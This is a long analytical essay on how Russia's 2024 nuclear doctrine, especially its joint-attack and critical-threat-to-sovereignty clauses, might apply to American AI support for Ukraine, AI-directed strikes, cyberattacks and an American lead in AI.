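The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion reaches everything in its line of sight, though its strength varies greatly from place to place. From 100 kilometres above Donetsk, the pulse would reach about 1,100 kilometres in every direction, an area that includes Moscow and the eastern part of Romania, a NATO member. At 30 kilometres, the radius would be about 600 kilometres, which would exclude Moscow but still include the Russian army on the front and its supply bases behind it.

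A nuclear explosion at high altitude can cause damage far away. In 1962 the American test Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and the radiation it left in space disabled several satellites. If Russia set off a similar explosion, it would risk its own satellites, including those that warn it of missile launches.

Russia's army uses drones on a vast scale too. It could warn some of its units to switch off and cover their equipment, but a general warning might reveal the plan, and power stations and telephone exchanges are too big to put in metal boxes. The argument is strongest for an army that depends less on commercial electronics than its enemy does. That might be true of Russia facing American forces with a long lead in AI, but it fits Russia's war with Ukraine much less well, because both sides there fight with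 drones.

#### The civilian economy

Kashin extended the argument from armies to economies in a November 2026 interview, reported in Govorit Moskva's *В ВШЭ констатировали усиление роли ядерного оружия* (2026). He said that nuclear weapons play a greater military role today than in the Cold War, because a digital economy is several orders of magnitude more vulnerable to even a very limited nuclear attack. One explosion could stop data from moving across a huge territory, he said, and the country might then be unable to make simple payments or keep essential services running.

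"Several orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold, and the report gives no calculation to support it. The direction of the change is more plausible than its size. The change also applies to Russia, whose banks and utilities also depend on data. If the United States answered an explosion over its territory with one over European Russia, Moscow would face the same chaos, so the vulnerability that makes the weapon attractive also strengthens the deterrent against using it.

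An American lead in AI rests largely on data centres and power grids in the United States. To threaten these with the electromagnetic pulse Kashin describes, Russia would have to detonate a nuclear weapon over or near American territory, which Washington would surely treat as a strategic nuclear attack. The pulse therefore does not give Russia a safer or more limited way to attack the lead itself than it already had.

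#### Escalation and the nuclear threat

Even in a local war, the other side could not know what the missile was for until it exploded. Warning systems would detect the launch and might calculate a path towards the front, but they could not show whether the warhead would explode high in the air or above a city. If the explosion disrupted communications in a NATO country or damaged American satellites, leaders would have to respond with less information. Kashin's first premise is that countries held back from using nuclear weapons during the Cold War because the gains were limited and the harm would have been colossal. The pulse may increase the gains and reduce the contamination, but it does not remove the risk of nuclear retaliation, which was the greatest potential harm.

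The 2024 text also doesn't make usefulness on the battlefield a condition for nuclear use, but a war of the kind Kashin imagines might still meet one of its conditions. A massive launch of drones across the Russian border meets paragraph 19(e), so the same attack could make nuclear use legally possible and give Russia a military reason for it. His column is more useful as an example of what could be argued after such an attack than as an account of current Russian policy.

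A few months earlier, Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone centre, had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same drones. He wrote in the newspaper Izvestia in July 2026 that they had reduced the "sacredness of the nuclear sword" to zero. According to Lenta.ru, he noted that nuclear status alone had once practically ruled out an attack by a non-nuclear state. Both views can be true, since a weapon may lose its power to deter small attacks while becoming more useful in a large war. Kuzyakin's complaint could even strengthen the case of those in Moscow who, like Karaganov, want Russia to make its nuclear threats more believable.

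## Aggression backed by a nuclear state

Under the joint-attack clause (paragraph 11 of the 2024 text), if a non-nuclear state commits aggression against Russia or its allies "with the participation or support of a nuclear state", Russia regards it as a joint attack by both. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but it plans some of its strikes inside Russia with the help of American AI. Whether the United States counts as a party to those strikes depends on this clause.

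The clause assigns responsibility for an attack but does not permit a nuclear response. Suppose Ukraine fires one cruise missile at a Russian ammunition depot, using coordinates supplied by American officers. If Moscow regards the strike as aggression and the coordinates as support, the United States counts as a co-attacker. But the strike hit only one depot, and Russia would still need one of the conditions in paragraph 19, such as a critical threat to its sovereignty. Suppose instead that Ukraine sends 1,000 drones across the border and Moscow decides that this is a massive launch under paragraph 19(e). That condition isn't limited to any particular country's drones, and paragraph 11 would let Russia hold both Ukraine and the United States responsible.

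Press accounts often omit the second step. Hancock (2024), in *Russia's New Nuclear Doctrine Takes Advantage of Ambiguity*, writes that an attack by a non-nuclear power could be grounds for nuclear retaliation if a nuclear-armed state backed it. Pavel Podvig, quoted in the same article, is more careful, saying that the 2024 text widened the range of scenarios for nuclear use but has "no automatic effect".

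The clause applies only when a nuclear state helps a non-nuclear one. It does not cover German help for Ukraine, because Germany has no nuclear weapons, and it would not cover American help for a British attack, because Britain has them. Within those limits it is very broad, since the supporter does not have to know about the attack, intend it or contribute much to it. Under international law, Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion when it strikes Russian military targets. But the text does not define "aggression", and Russian commentators apply the clause to those strikes.

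### Allies and host countries

Under paragraph 10, aggression by one member of a military alliance counts as aggression by the whole alliance. Ukraine is not in NATO, so this paragraph alone does not make NATO responsible for a Ukrainian attack. Under paragraph 11, however, a Ukrainian attack with American support could count as a joint attack. The United States would then be an aggressor, and so would every other NATO member under paragraph 10.

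Paragraph 10 of the 2024 doctrine would count Portugal as an aggressor if Poland sent troops to fight Russia, even if Poland had not consulted Portugal. NATO's own treaty has no such rule. Article 5 commits members to help an ally under attack, but it does not make them parties to an attack that one of them starts.

Paragraph 9 concerns the states that Russia aims to deter. Its new sentence adds those that provide territory, airspace or waters "and resources" for preparing and committing aggression, according to the Russian original reprinted by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute. On a strict reading, a state must provide both a place and resources. A country that sold Ukraine computer chips but did not let anyone use its territory would then fall outside the sentence. A country that hosted a data centre running Ukraine's strike-planning software might fall within it, since it would provide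 both land and electricity. The text does not specify whether the host government must know what the servers are used for.

Meeting this description does not by itself allow Russia to strike a host country. Starchak (2024) notes in *Is Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Worth the Paper It's Written On?* that Russian officials had repeatedly denied planning to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Starchak thinks the 2024 text now puts that option in an official document.

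### The missile dispute of 2024

Two weeks before he announced the joint-attack clause, Putin explained what he would count as Western participation. Washington and London were then considering whether to let Ukraine fire Western long-range missiles deep into Russia. A reporter in St Petersburg asked Putin about this on 12 September 2024, and the Kremlin published his reply as *Answer to a media question* (2024).

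He said Western precision missiles were "a completely different story" from the drones that Ukraine was already sending into Russia. He argued that Ukraine could not use the missiles without intelligence from NATO countries' satellites and, perhaps most important, that only NATO military personnel could assign their flight missions. Permission to fire them would therefore mean that NATO countries were at war with Russia, he said, and Russia would take "appropriate decisions" in response.

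In *Does Western Help With Missile Targeting Cross Putin's Red Line*, published by Russia Matters, Simon Saradzhyan identified a problem with this argument. Ukraine had been firing British Storm Shadow missiles at Crimea and other land that Putin calls Russian since at least 2023, and had reportedly used satellite intelligence from NATO countries since the first half of 2022. If Putin was right about the personnel, Western specialists had been programming strikes on what he considers Russian territory for over a year, and he had not responded as he now threatened to.

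Saradzhyan concluded that Putin cared less about who entered the data than about what the missiles could hit. The most advanced Storm Shadows can reportedly carry a 450-kilogram warhead 555 kilometres, far enough in theory to reach Moscow from Ukrainian-held territory. Strikes deep inside Russia would also make the war felt by people whom Putin had tried to shield from it.

The day after Putin announced the joint-attack clause, the Kremlin called the planned changes a signal to Western countries that they would face consequences for taking part in attacks on Russia (Reuters, *Kremlin Says Changes to Russia's Nuclear Policy Are Signal to West*, 2024). Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the warning covered attacks "by various means, not necessarily nuclear" (The Moscow Times, *Putin Lowers Threshold for Using Nuclear Weapons in Updated Doctrine*).

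On the day of the decree and the ATACMS strike on Bryansk, Russian military commentator Mikhail Khodarenok wrote that paragraph 11 "fully applies" to the American decision to allow such strikes, according to Russia Matters. Peskov cited the critical-threat clause instead and, when reporters asked about the first strikes, said only that he was confident the military was "in control", Starchak writes. Two days after the Bryansk strike, Russia fired its new Oreshnik missile, without a nuclear warhead, at Ukraine. By Putin's account of how ATACMS missiles worked, NATO personnel had taken part in the strikes, but Russia's immediate military response was against only Ukraine, the non-nuclear partner.

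### American AI in Ukraine's strikes

American help with targeting began well before the missile dispute, and people provided much of it. A New York Times investigation found that a secret partnership run from a US base in Wiesbaden, Germany, had passed precise targeting information to Ukrainian soldiers in the field, according to Deccan Herald's *Key takeaways from United States secret military partnership with Ukraine*. The Pentagon had always insisted that Kyiv made the targeting decisions, but The Spectator Australia concluded from the investigation that the Americans and British were nearly "fellow orchestrators" of the battles.

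The best-documented AI support comes from Palantir, an American company that makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in May 2026. Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine's work with the company included using AI to process intelligence and using Palantir's technology to plan strikes deep inside Russia.

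The Insider's *General AI* describes several of the systems. Ukraine uses Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine data from different satellites for reconnaissance and targeting. Its military intelligence agency plans long-range drone raids with a platform called PRISMA, which uses data on where Russia detected or shot down earlier drones to calculate routes around Russian air defences. PRISMA can process thousands of routes at once. A pro-war Russian Telegram channel has suggested that it runs on Palantir's Gotham software, but Fedorov has not said that Ukraine's forces use Gotham.

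Some of the weapons also carry American AI. Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet, an attack drone that costs $10,000 to $11,000. Its software recognises vehicles by details such as size, tracks and markings, ranks them as targets and presents a choice for the operator to confirm. If the drone loses contact, it selects a target and attacks by itself. Ukraine became known for using Hornets against the land route from Russia to Crimea, much of which runs through occupied Ukrainian territory.

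Russia has responded to Palantir's involvement with accusations and a conventional strike. According to the Russian state news outlet Vesti, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said in July 2026 that the company was one of the biggest threats to the modern world and that "outright fascists" ran it. She directed the accusation at the company, and Vesti mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor a joint attack. On 17 September Russia struck the De Novo data centre in Kyiv, according to Sputnik's *Russia Targets Palantir-Linked Data Center in Ukraine, Complicating Kill Chain Targeting* (2026). Anatoliy Matviychuk, a retired colonel, told Sputnik that the attack would eliminate databases that Ukraine used to target sites deep inside Russia.

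The effect may be smaller than he expected. PRISMA's command network is distributed, so Ukraine can lose one site without abandoning an operation. Ukraine could also keep its data abroad. If the servers were in Poland, Russia could reach them physically only by attacking a NATO member. Paragraph 9 would give Russia grounds for threatening Poland, but an attack would risk war with the whole alliance.

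Russia's response to autonomous drones like the Hornet has been largely technical. Russia and Ukraine are racing to build drones that keep working when the enemy jams their signals. Neither the drones nor the planning software has caused a dispute like the one over missiles, even though Ukraine has regularly reported hitting targets 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres from the front since March 2026, well beyond the range of a Storm Shadow.

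### From selling chips to operating weapons

"Participation or support" could cover almost anything from a sale of computer parts to an American crew firing a missile. Putin's 2024 argument suggests two tests for narrowing it: whether the attacker depends on information that only the nuclear state can supply, and whether that state's personnel do part of the work. The 2024 doctrine contains neither test, but they are the best public guide to what he has in mind. The table applies them to five kinds of American help with a Ukrainian attack on Russia.

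| American help | Does Ukraine depend on American information? | Do Americans do part of the work? | Answer under paragraph 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | No | No | Left open, with a weak case for "support" |
| Licensing a general AI model | Usually not | No | Left open |
| Supplying AI that analyses satellite images | Yes, if the images are American | Not necessarily | "Support", if Ukraine uses it for the attack |
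| Choosing targets with AI | Probably | Yes, if Americans run the system | "Support", and perhaps "participation" |
| Operating the weapons | Probably | Yes | "Participation" |

Chips are the weakest case because they have so many uses and are resold so many times. Investigators have repeatedly found American chips in Russian missiles. If every sale counted as support, the United States would be supporting both sides of the war. Moscow would have a better argument if Washington gave Ukraine chips specifically for guiding missiles.

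A general AI model is harder to classify. Ukrainian officers might use the same licence to translate repair manuals and to plan a drone's route. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can end the service at any time, so its help is ongoing, unlike a past sale of chips. But paragraph 11 requires the support of a nuclear *state*, and a licence comes from a company. Russia could reply that Washington controls exports and could have blocked the licence. The same argument could implicate China, also a nuclear state, if Ukraine planned a strike with a model that a Chinese company had put online for anyone to download. Moscow would be very unlikely to accuse China of a joint attack.

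Whether satellite analysis counts as American support depends largely on who owns the images. If they come from American government satellites, the United States is supporting the strike in any ordinary sense. If Ukraine buys commercial images and runs the software itself, Washington may only have allowed the sale. The target's location also matters, because the clause concerns aggression against Russia. Software that finds a Russian tank in Donetsk helps Ukraine fight on its own territory. Moscow claims Donetsk as Russian, but Grajewski notes that the doctrine does not specify whether its conditions apply to the annexed provinces.

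Suppose an American targeting system ranks 500 Russian fuel depots and air bases, and a Ukrainian officer approves the top 20 without changing the list. Kyiv has made the final decision, as the Pentagon always said it did, but the software has done most of the selecting. In UNITED24 Media's *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, Karp stresses that people must be able to "pull the plug" up to the last moment, and says Ukrainians have made what Palantir built much more useful. The argument that the United States is participating weakens as Ukrainians do more of this work themselves.

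AI therefore affects Putin's two tests differently. It can replace the foreign specialists whose role he considered most important, because Ukrainian officers can use software to do work that once required Americans. But it can also make Ukraine more dependent on American satellites and servers. A government could cite the absence of American specialists to avoid blame, or Ukraine's dependence to assign it.

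If American personnel launched or steered the weapons, that would clearly be participation under the text, and Russia would hardly need the clause to call the United States an attacker. The text is less clear about autonomous weapons. When a Hornet loses contact and picks a target, no one is steering it. The Ukrainians who launched it are still its operators in the ordinary sense, while the American company only made it. If the company kept retraining the software on new footage from the front, its role would look more like continuing support.

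The president judges every case short of direct operation. Meduza's *Putin has approved Russia's updated nuclear doctrine* (2024) observes that the United States, Britain and France all openly support Ukraine, which leaves open when Moscow would decide that a joint attack justified nuclear use. It adds that states usually answer such questions in their doctrines, since a clear line deters better. Russia may prefer uncertainty because it can discourage kinds of help that Moscow would never try to punish, but this effect weakens as the West gives more of that help without consequences.

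### A new rule or an old exception

Some analysts think paragraphs 9 to 11 widen the range of countries Russia might strike. In *Putin's new nuclear doctrine*, Alberque (2024) reads them as making all of NATO a possible target whenever Russia feels threatened. Dmitry Stefanovich told RIAC that they remove "nuclear immunity" from non-nuclear countries that attack Russia with a nuclear power's support, and from non-nuclear members of nuclear alliances.

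The other reading is that Russia only restated the old exception to its 1995 promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. Grajewski points out that the United States, Britain and France gave the same pledge, so Moscow can answer Western criticism by citing the West's own words. According to UNITED24 Media's *Putin Redefines Russia's Red Lines*, Maxim Starchak also sees an echo of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, under which Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal in return for security assurances.

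Some older Russian wording was broader than the 2024 clause. The 1993 doctrine allowed nuclear use against an aggressor that merely had an agreement with a nuclear state, even if that state did nothing to help, according to The Moscow Times' *Doctrine Under Dispute*. According to Arms Control Today's *Putin Signs New Military Doctrine, Fleshing Out Security Concept*, early drafts of the 2000 doctrine left out the promise to non-nuclear states, and a senior Russian official confirmed that this was deliberate. The final version restored the promise along with its exception.

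But the exception in 2000 determined when a non-nuclear state lost its protection. In the translation in Arms Control Today's *Russia's Military Doctrine* (2000), it covered attacks "carried out or supported by a state without nuclear weapons" jointly with a nuclear state or under an alliance with one. In the 2024 clause, the supporter is the nuclear state rather than the non-nuclear one, and the clause makes it responsible for its partner's attack.

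How much this changes depends on the country. Under the old exception, Ukraine would already have lost its protection if it attacked Russia jointly with the United States. Russia's promise never protected the United States, because it covered only non-nuclear states. For the United States, the change is that Russia can now cite a published rule when it describes American software or intelligence as part of an attack.

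The change is greatest for a non-nuclear ally that takes no part in an attack. Portugal, for example, would keep its protection under the 1995 promise unless it carried out or sustained an attack itself. But Moscow could use paragraphs 10 and 11 together to call Portugal an aggressor because the United States had helped Ukraine. The 2024 text does not revoke the 1995 promise, so Russia now has two public positions that apply to Portugal and are hard to reconcile.

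## A critical threat to sovereignty

The critical-threat clause, in paragraphs 18 and 19(d) of the 2024 text, allows a nuclear response to aggression against Russia or Belarus that involves conventional weapons and creates "a critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of either country. Russian leaders use the word "sovereignty" so broadly that they could easily call an American lead in AI a threat to it. But the clause also requires aggression and conventional weapons, and a lead on its own involves neither.

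### The parts of the clause

The 2024 text does not define aggression, but paragraph 6 names international law among the foundations of Russia's nuclear policy. The UN General Assembly defined aggression in 1974 as a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence. If Russia uses the word the same way, almost any armed attack threatens its sovereignty or territory to some degree, and only the word "critical" distinguishes a border raid from an attack that could justify nuclear use.

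The 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on Belarus alone, if the attack critically threatens Belarusian sovereignty. Putin said in September 2024 that he had agreed the changes with the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko (Sputnik, 2024).

The clause sets no minimum size for the attack. Russia's 2000 military doctrine did, because it allowed nuclear use only against "large-scale aggression" in situations critical for national security, as translated in NTI's *Russia's 2000 Military Doctrine*. Taranov argues that the 2024 revision mirrors that wording, but the revision brings back "critical" without "large-scale". A small attack with severe consequences could therefore meet the 2024 test. This matters for AI because better targeting can do more damage with fewer weapons.

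Like the 2024 text, the 2020 text required aggression with conventional weapons. It did not require Russia to wait until the state was collapsing, since the translators at CNA note that its test could also be translated as "when the very existence of the state is under threat". The 2020 test was limited to threats to the state's survival, whereas the 2024 test covers lesser stakes and relies on how serious the threat is, which is much more a matter of opinion.

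The clause protects sovereignty and territorial integrity, and sovereignty is the less novel of the two. In 1997, Russia's National Security Concept reserved nuclear weapons for threats to the country's existence "as an independent sovereign state", according to Open Nuclear Network's *Everything Old Is New Again*. Under that wording, an enemy's attempt to install a puppet government in Moscow would have counted as such a threat, even if Russia's borders stayed the same. Territorial integrity is different, because Russia could lose a region and still be an independent state.

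### Why "critical" has no measure

Russia has not said publicly how much lost territory, how many casualties or how much economic damage would make a threat critical. "There is no broad interpretation of what that means," Pavel Podvig told The Moscow Times. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's translation uses "critical threat" in paragraph 18 and "grave threat" in 19(d), while the Foreign Ministry's English version uses "critical" in both.

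Other official documents do little to clarify what "critical" means. The Kremlin's *On the National Security Strategy of the Russian Federation* (2021) uses the word for Russia's dependence on imported technology, and also for its dependence on imported seeds and fish-farming stock. Since dependence on imported seeds or fish stock is not a plausible reason for nuclear war, the word has no fixed level of seriousness in Russian official language.

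Publishing a threshold would have drawbacks for Moscow. If Russia announced that losing 5% of its territory would be critical, an enemy might feel safe taking 4%. If the enemy took 6%, Putin would have to carry out his threat or show that it was empty. Prokhor Tebin, one of the experts RIAC asked about the 2024 text, thinks its remaining ambiguity makes planning harder for adversaries and gives Russia's leaders more flexibility. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, the editor of Russia Matters, objects that Moscow also decides for itself what its sovereignty and territory include, and that it now counts Crimea and the Donbas as part of Russia.

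The armed forces may have more exact, secret criteria. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported on leaked military documents that set a lower threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons than Russia has stated publicly. One criterion was an enemy landing on Russian territory, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Nuclear Strike Threshold Lower Than Publicly Stated* (2024). The documents predate the critical-threat clause, so they cannot show how Russia would apply it. But war plans need criteria like a landing, which officers can recognise when it happens.

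### What Russia means by sovereignty

In ordinary legal usage, a sovereign state governs its own territory and does not take orders from another. Grajewski finds this idea in the work of the Soviet legal theorist Grigory Tunkin and describes how later Russian writers broadened it. The strategist Andrey Kokoshin wrote of "real sovereignty", the ability to resist Western encroachment on Russia's political, economic and military autonomy. Vladislav Surkov, then a senior Kremlin official, promoted the slogan "sovereign democracy", which presented challenges to the Kremlin's authority as attacks on Russia itself.

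Russia's official strategies now apply the word "sovereignty" to many parts of national life. The table lists the main kinds. The first four come from the 2021 National Security Strategy and the last from the 2019 version of the national AI strategy.

| Kind of sovereignty | What endangers it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Computer attacks, foreign equipment, global internet companies | Russian technology and better-protected networks |
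| Economic | Dependence on imported technology and components | Domestic production |
| Financial | Dependence on other countries' payment systems and the dollar | Russian payment systems and trade in national currencies |
| Cultural | "Westernization" and psychological operations | Education, media policy and protection of the Russian language |
| Technological | A few companies' dominance of the AI market | Preference for Russian AI |

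Putin approved the AI strategy in October 2019 and amended it in February 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The 2019 text defines technological sovereignty as the "necessary level" of Russian self-reliance in AI and lists it as one of seven principles, alongside support for competition and "reasonable thrift". The strategy raises concerns about companies and growth. It says that a handful of market leaders are trying to secure their dominance and keep others out, and that weak Russian AI would leave the country economically and technologically behind.

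Putin has since described the danger more strongly. At a Moscow conference on 26 November 2026, he said that dependence on foreign AI put Russia's security and values at risk, according to Anadolu's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı* (2026). He said that Russia must not be in a position where someone presses a button and everything stops working, and that it had experienced this before. He also warned that models trained on foreign values shape the thinking of millions of people without their noticing.

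In the same speech, Putin revised his old claim that the leader in AI would rule the world. He said the situation had changed fundamentally and that having the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority. This view suits Russia, which does not have the most advanced AI. Still, Putin would be unlikely to play down the value of an American lead if he were preparing to treat it as a mortal danger.

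Given this broad usage, Grajewski reads sovereignty in the 2024 nuclear clause as covering regime stability, freedom from outside political interference, economic autonomy and control over the country's information space. On this reading, Moscow could present even economic sanctions as a possible trigger for nuclear use, and treat a threat to Putin's rule as a threat to the state.

Her account of the word is well founded. Paragraph 6 of the 2024 text also names other defence and security documents as part of its legal basis, so the National Security Strategy is a reasonable guide to its vocabulary. But that strategy lists nuclear deterrence among the tasks of national defence and does not mention it in the sections on information, the economy, technology or culture. Russia could therefore have too little technological sovereignty, as it uses the term, without having grounds under the doctrine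 to use nuclear weapons.

### The argument about AI dominance

Someone in Moscow could make the following argument for applying the clause to an American AI lead. Russia's sovereignty includes technological independence and control over its information space. If banks, ministries and factories everywhere depended on AI controlled by American companies, Russia would have to use that AI on the companies' terms or fall far behind. Washington could then cut Russia off, spy on it or influence what its citizens believed. It could coerce Russia without military force, and a state that another can coerce in this way is no longer fully sovereign. Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against critical threats to its sovereignty, so it could use them against this one.

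Most of these steps are consistent with what Russian officials already say, but the last one leaves out half of the clause. Paragraph 18 covers a critical threat to sovereignty only if it arises from aggression with conventional weapons. Neither market dominance nor a language model meets that condition. The Russian government also said in 2022 that the 2020 doctrine could not be read expansively.

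Russia has a separate published policy for threats to sovereignty that involve no armed attack. Paragraph 99 of the National Security Strategy, in its Russian text, concerns "unfriendly actions" by foreign states that threaten Russia's sovereignty and territorial integrity. These expressly include economic sanctions and the use of modern information technology. Russia considers itself entitled to respond with "symmetric and asymmetric measures".

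The "asymmetric measures" have no stated upper limit. Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of the Security Council, said they would mainly be special economic measures, "but also coercive forceful methods if necessary", according to Defense News' *Russia’s security strategy envisages forceful methods* (2021). His deputy, Alexander Venediktov, called the paragraph a clear signal to anyone who tried to start a "hybrid war" against Russia, in TASS's *Russia to fend off hostile outside interference, official vows*. Neither man mentioned nuclear weapons in these remarks. The 2024 text's drafters knew this paragraph but left out its references to sanctions and information technology. They used the same pair of terms, sovereignty and territorial integrity, but kept the requirement of a conventional attack.

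Oleg Krivolapov, another of RIAC's experts, reads the 2024 conditions as a closed list, from which adversaries should understand that Moscow will use nuclear weapons only against the forms of aggression it has named. Alberque thinks Russia's real policy is to use them whenever Putin considers it necessary. If Alberque is right, the limits of the list would not protect a country that led in AI from a Russian president who had decided to attack. But then the clause would not be the reason for the attack, and Moscow would have to explain to China, India and other partners why it had gone beyond its own published rules.

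### Economic dependence on foreign AI

Suppose Russian hospitals, banks and railways come to rely on AI that runs on servers abroad, and the American government orders the companies to end the service. Card payments fail, trains stop, hospitals lose their records, and some people might die. This is Putin's button, and most Russians would probably agree that it had damaged the country's sovereignty. But the sovereignty test would exclude the case because nobody has used a conventional weapon, and withdrawing a service is much closer to the sanctions in paragraph 99 than to an armed attack. The old existence test would have excluded it for the same reason.

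Russia can also do a lot to prevent it. A model that Russian engineers have downloaded to their own computers will keep working whatever its makers decide, though it may still carry the foreign values that worry Putin. According to RT, he said at the conference that Russia would continue to bet on "sovereign" foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models built in Russia. A government that can remove a dependence by spending money has little reason to threaten nuclear war over it.

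### An AI-run influence campaign

In a second case, a foreign intelligence service uses AI to run millions of accounts that argue with individual Russians in their own dialects about their own grievances. Trust in the government collapses before an election. The National Security Strategy describes something similar when it accuses unfriendly countries of exploiting social problems to destroy Russia's unity and of promoting "color revolutions", the Russian term for foreign-backed popular uprisings. On Grajewski's broad reading, a threat to the regime is a threat to sovereignty, and Putin might well consider this one critical.

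A hostile information campaign still falls far short of the requirement of conventional weapons. Russia's 2021 National Security Strategy calls for countering such campaigns with counter-intelligence, controls on information and more persuasive Russian media. In *New National Security Strategy Is a Paranoid's Charter* (The Moscow Times, 2021), Mark Galeotti points out that the strategy is a broad planning document, not an operational one, and that it affirms sovereignty over the information space in general terms.

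The answer is less clear if the campaign leads to fighting. Suppose the messages help start an armed revolt in the North Caucasus, and a foreign state sends the rebels weapons and advisers. Conventional weapons would then be in use on Russian soil, and territorial integrity would be at stake. Moscow would still have to call the foreign state an aggressor. The UN definition covers states that send armed bands abroad or are substantially involved in their attacks, so much would depend on how closely the advisers were involved in the fighting. The AI would have helped cause the war, but the weapons and the foreign role in the fighting would bring the case close to meeting the clause's terms.

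### AI-directed strikes that cripple the state

The third case can meet every part of the clause. Suppose an enemy has 60 conventional missiles. If it fires one at each of 60 power stations, engineers may be able to route electricity around much of the damage. An AI system that has modelled the whole grid might instead assign the same 60 missiles to 20 substations, three to each, because losing those substations would split the network and leave Moscow, the main railways and the banks without power for weeks. Only the second attack might leave the government unable to run the country.

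The second attack is aggression with conventional weapons and could plausibly create a critical threat to sovereignty. Sixty missiles might not count as a "massive" launch under paragraph 19(e), but paragraph 19(d) sets no minimum. The attack would have the same legal status if human planners had chosen the same 20 substations, but AI could matter greatly in practice by letting an enemy do critical damage with a force that Russia had considered too small to be dangerous. If Ukraine fired the missiles and the United States ran the software, the joint-attack clause would determine who was responsible.

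A long campaign is harder to judge than a single strike. If drones disabled 2% of Russia's oil-refining capacity each week and Russia repaired none of it, half would be out of action after 25 weeks. No single raid would be critical, but the clause refers to aggression, which can be a whole campaign, so Moscow could add the damage together. Grajewski similarly reads the revision as a signal that Russia might consider nuclear use if the cumulative effect of Western military support led to large losses of territory. The doctrine does not specify when such cumulative damage becomes critical.

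The old test might also have covered the most severe version of this case, because a government that cannot supply its cities, pay its soldiers or communicate with its regions is in danger of ceasing to exist. Under the new test, Moscow could claim the right to act earlier.

### Whether a cyberattack counts as conventional

An AI-run cyberattack might black out the same cities without missiles. Whether the clause covers it depends on the meaning of *obychnoye oruzhiye* ("ordinary weapons"), which the 2024 text does not define.

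The best argument for including cyberattacks is that "conventional" covers every weapon except nuclear, chemical and biological ones, so malicious software, if it is a weapon at all, must be a conventional one. The Russian Defence Ministry's *Conceptual Views on the Activities of the Armed Forces in the Information Space* (2011) supports the premise that software can be a weapon. It defines an "information weapon" as the information technologies, means and methods used to wage information war. It also claims a right of self-defence, by any means that international law allows, if a conflict in the information space reaches a crisis.

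At least one Russian specialist, the military theorist V. I. Tsymbal, went much further. He told a conference in Moscow in 1995 that Russia would not regard information warfare against it as a non-military phase of a conflict, even if nobody died. He said Russia kept the right to respond with nuclear weapons because such an attack on the economy or on state and military command could be catastrophic. Russia's conventional forces were very weak at the time, and none of its public doctrines since then has adopted his position.

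Russian documents more often treat information technology as a separate category. The 2014 military doctrine lists its hostile use separately from conventional weapons, and paragraph 99 of the National Security Strategy groups it with sanctions. *Russian Views on Electronic and Information Warfare*, an older American study of Russian military writing, quotes a passage that distinguishes "information warfare" systems from highly accurate weapons and from non-military means of influence. Russia's Information Security Doctrine does call for strategic deterrence to prevent wars arising from the use of information technology, according to Digital Watch's *Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation*. But a policy of deterring an attack does not necessarily permit a nuclear response to it, as the list of military dangers in the 2024 nuclear doctrine shows.

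The structure of paragraph 19 also counts against including cyberattacks. The command clause, 19(c), refers to an adversary's "actions" without mentioning weapons, while the critical-threat clause, 19(d), requires conventional weapons. The drafters evidently could have worded 19(d) to cover any kind of attack. A cyberattack alone therefore probably falls outside it, however much damage the attack does to the civilian economy. But a Russian leader facing a national blackout and thousands of deaths could use the leftover-category argument without contradicting any published definition.

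An attack that combines conventional weapons with other means fits the clause more easily. In the Russian sentence, the word for "creating" agrees grammatically with "aggression", not with "weapons". So the aggression as a whole has to create the critical threat, and conventional weapons only have to be part of it. If AI-run malware shut down the power grid while a dozen missiles destroyed the depots that hold spare transformers, the malware would do most of the harm, but the missiles would meet the requirement for conventional weapons. Putin's description in September 2024 was narrower. He spoke of an enemy that, "using conventional weapons, creates a critical threat to our sovereignty", which suggests that the weapons themselves must create the threat. The decree has greater authority than the speech, and its wording lets Moscow apply the clause to more kinds of attack.

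### A lower threshold or a vaguer one

British Pugwash's *Russia’s Updated Declaration concerning its Nuclear-Weapon-Use Doctrine* (2024) argues that the change "can only be interpreted as a widening" of the circumstances for nuclear use. Alberque adds that the new test is far more subjective, which lets Russia apply it to more abstract threats.

The main alternative reading is Krivolapov's, that the new phrase probably explains what Russia had always meant by a threat to the state's existence, namely a critical threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Dmitry Stefanovich notes that Russian officials had used the phrase before, which lends this reading some support, as does the 1997 wording about an "independent sovereign state". Vadim Kozyulin thinks the threshold is noticeably lower but the red lines are now clearly defined. This fits the longer list of military dangers better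 than it fits this clause, whose central word is undefined.

PISM and Grajewski put more weight on the uncertainty. PISM sees no increased danger of nuclear use in Ukraine, because "critical threat" leaves Putin considerable discretion and a nuclear attack would still be very risky for him. Grajewski thinks the text is mainly useful for manipulating Western governments through this uncertainty. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2024) doubts that this works. It reads the clause as a signal that the Kremlin would take extreme steps over a threat to a single region, and calls the signal unconvincing.

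Much of the disagreement comes from treating the clause as one change when it contains two, one about territory and one about sovereignty. The threshold for territory clearly fell, as Grajewski's example of Kursk shows, and Krivolapov's explanation doesn't work there. He has a better case on sovereignty, because an attack serious enough to end Russia's independence would also have met the old test. The new wording mainly makes it harder to tell how much less serious an attack could be and still qualify.

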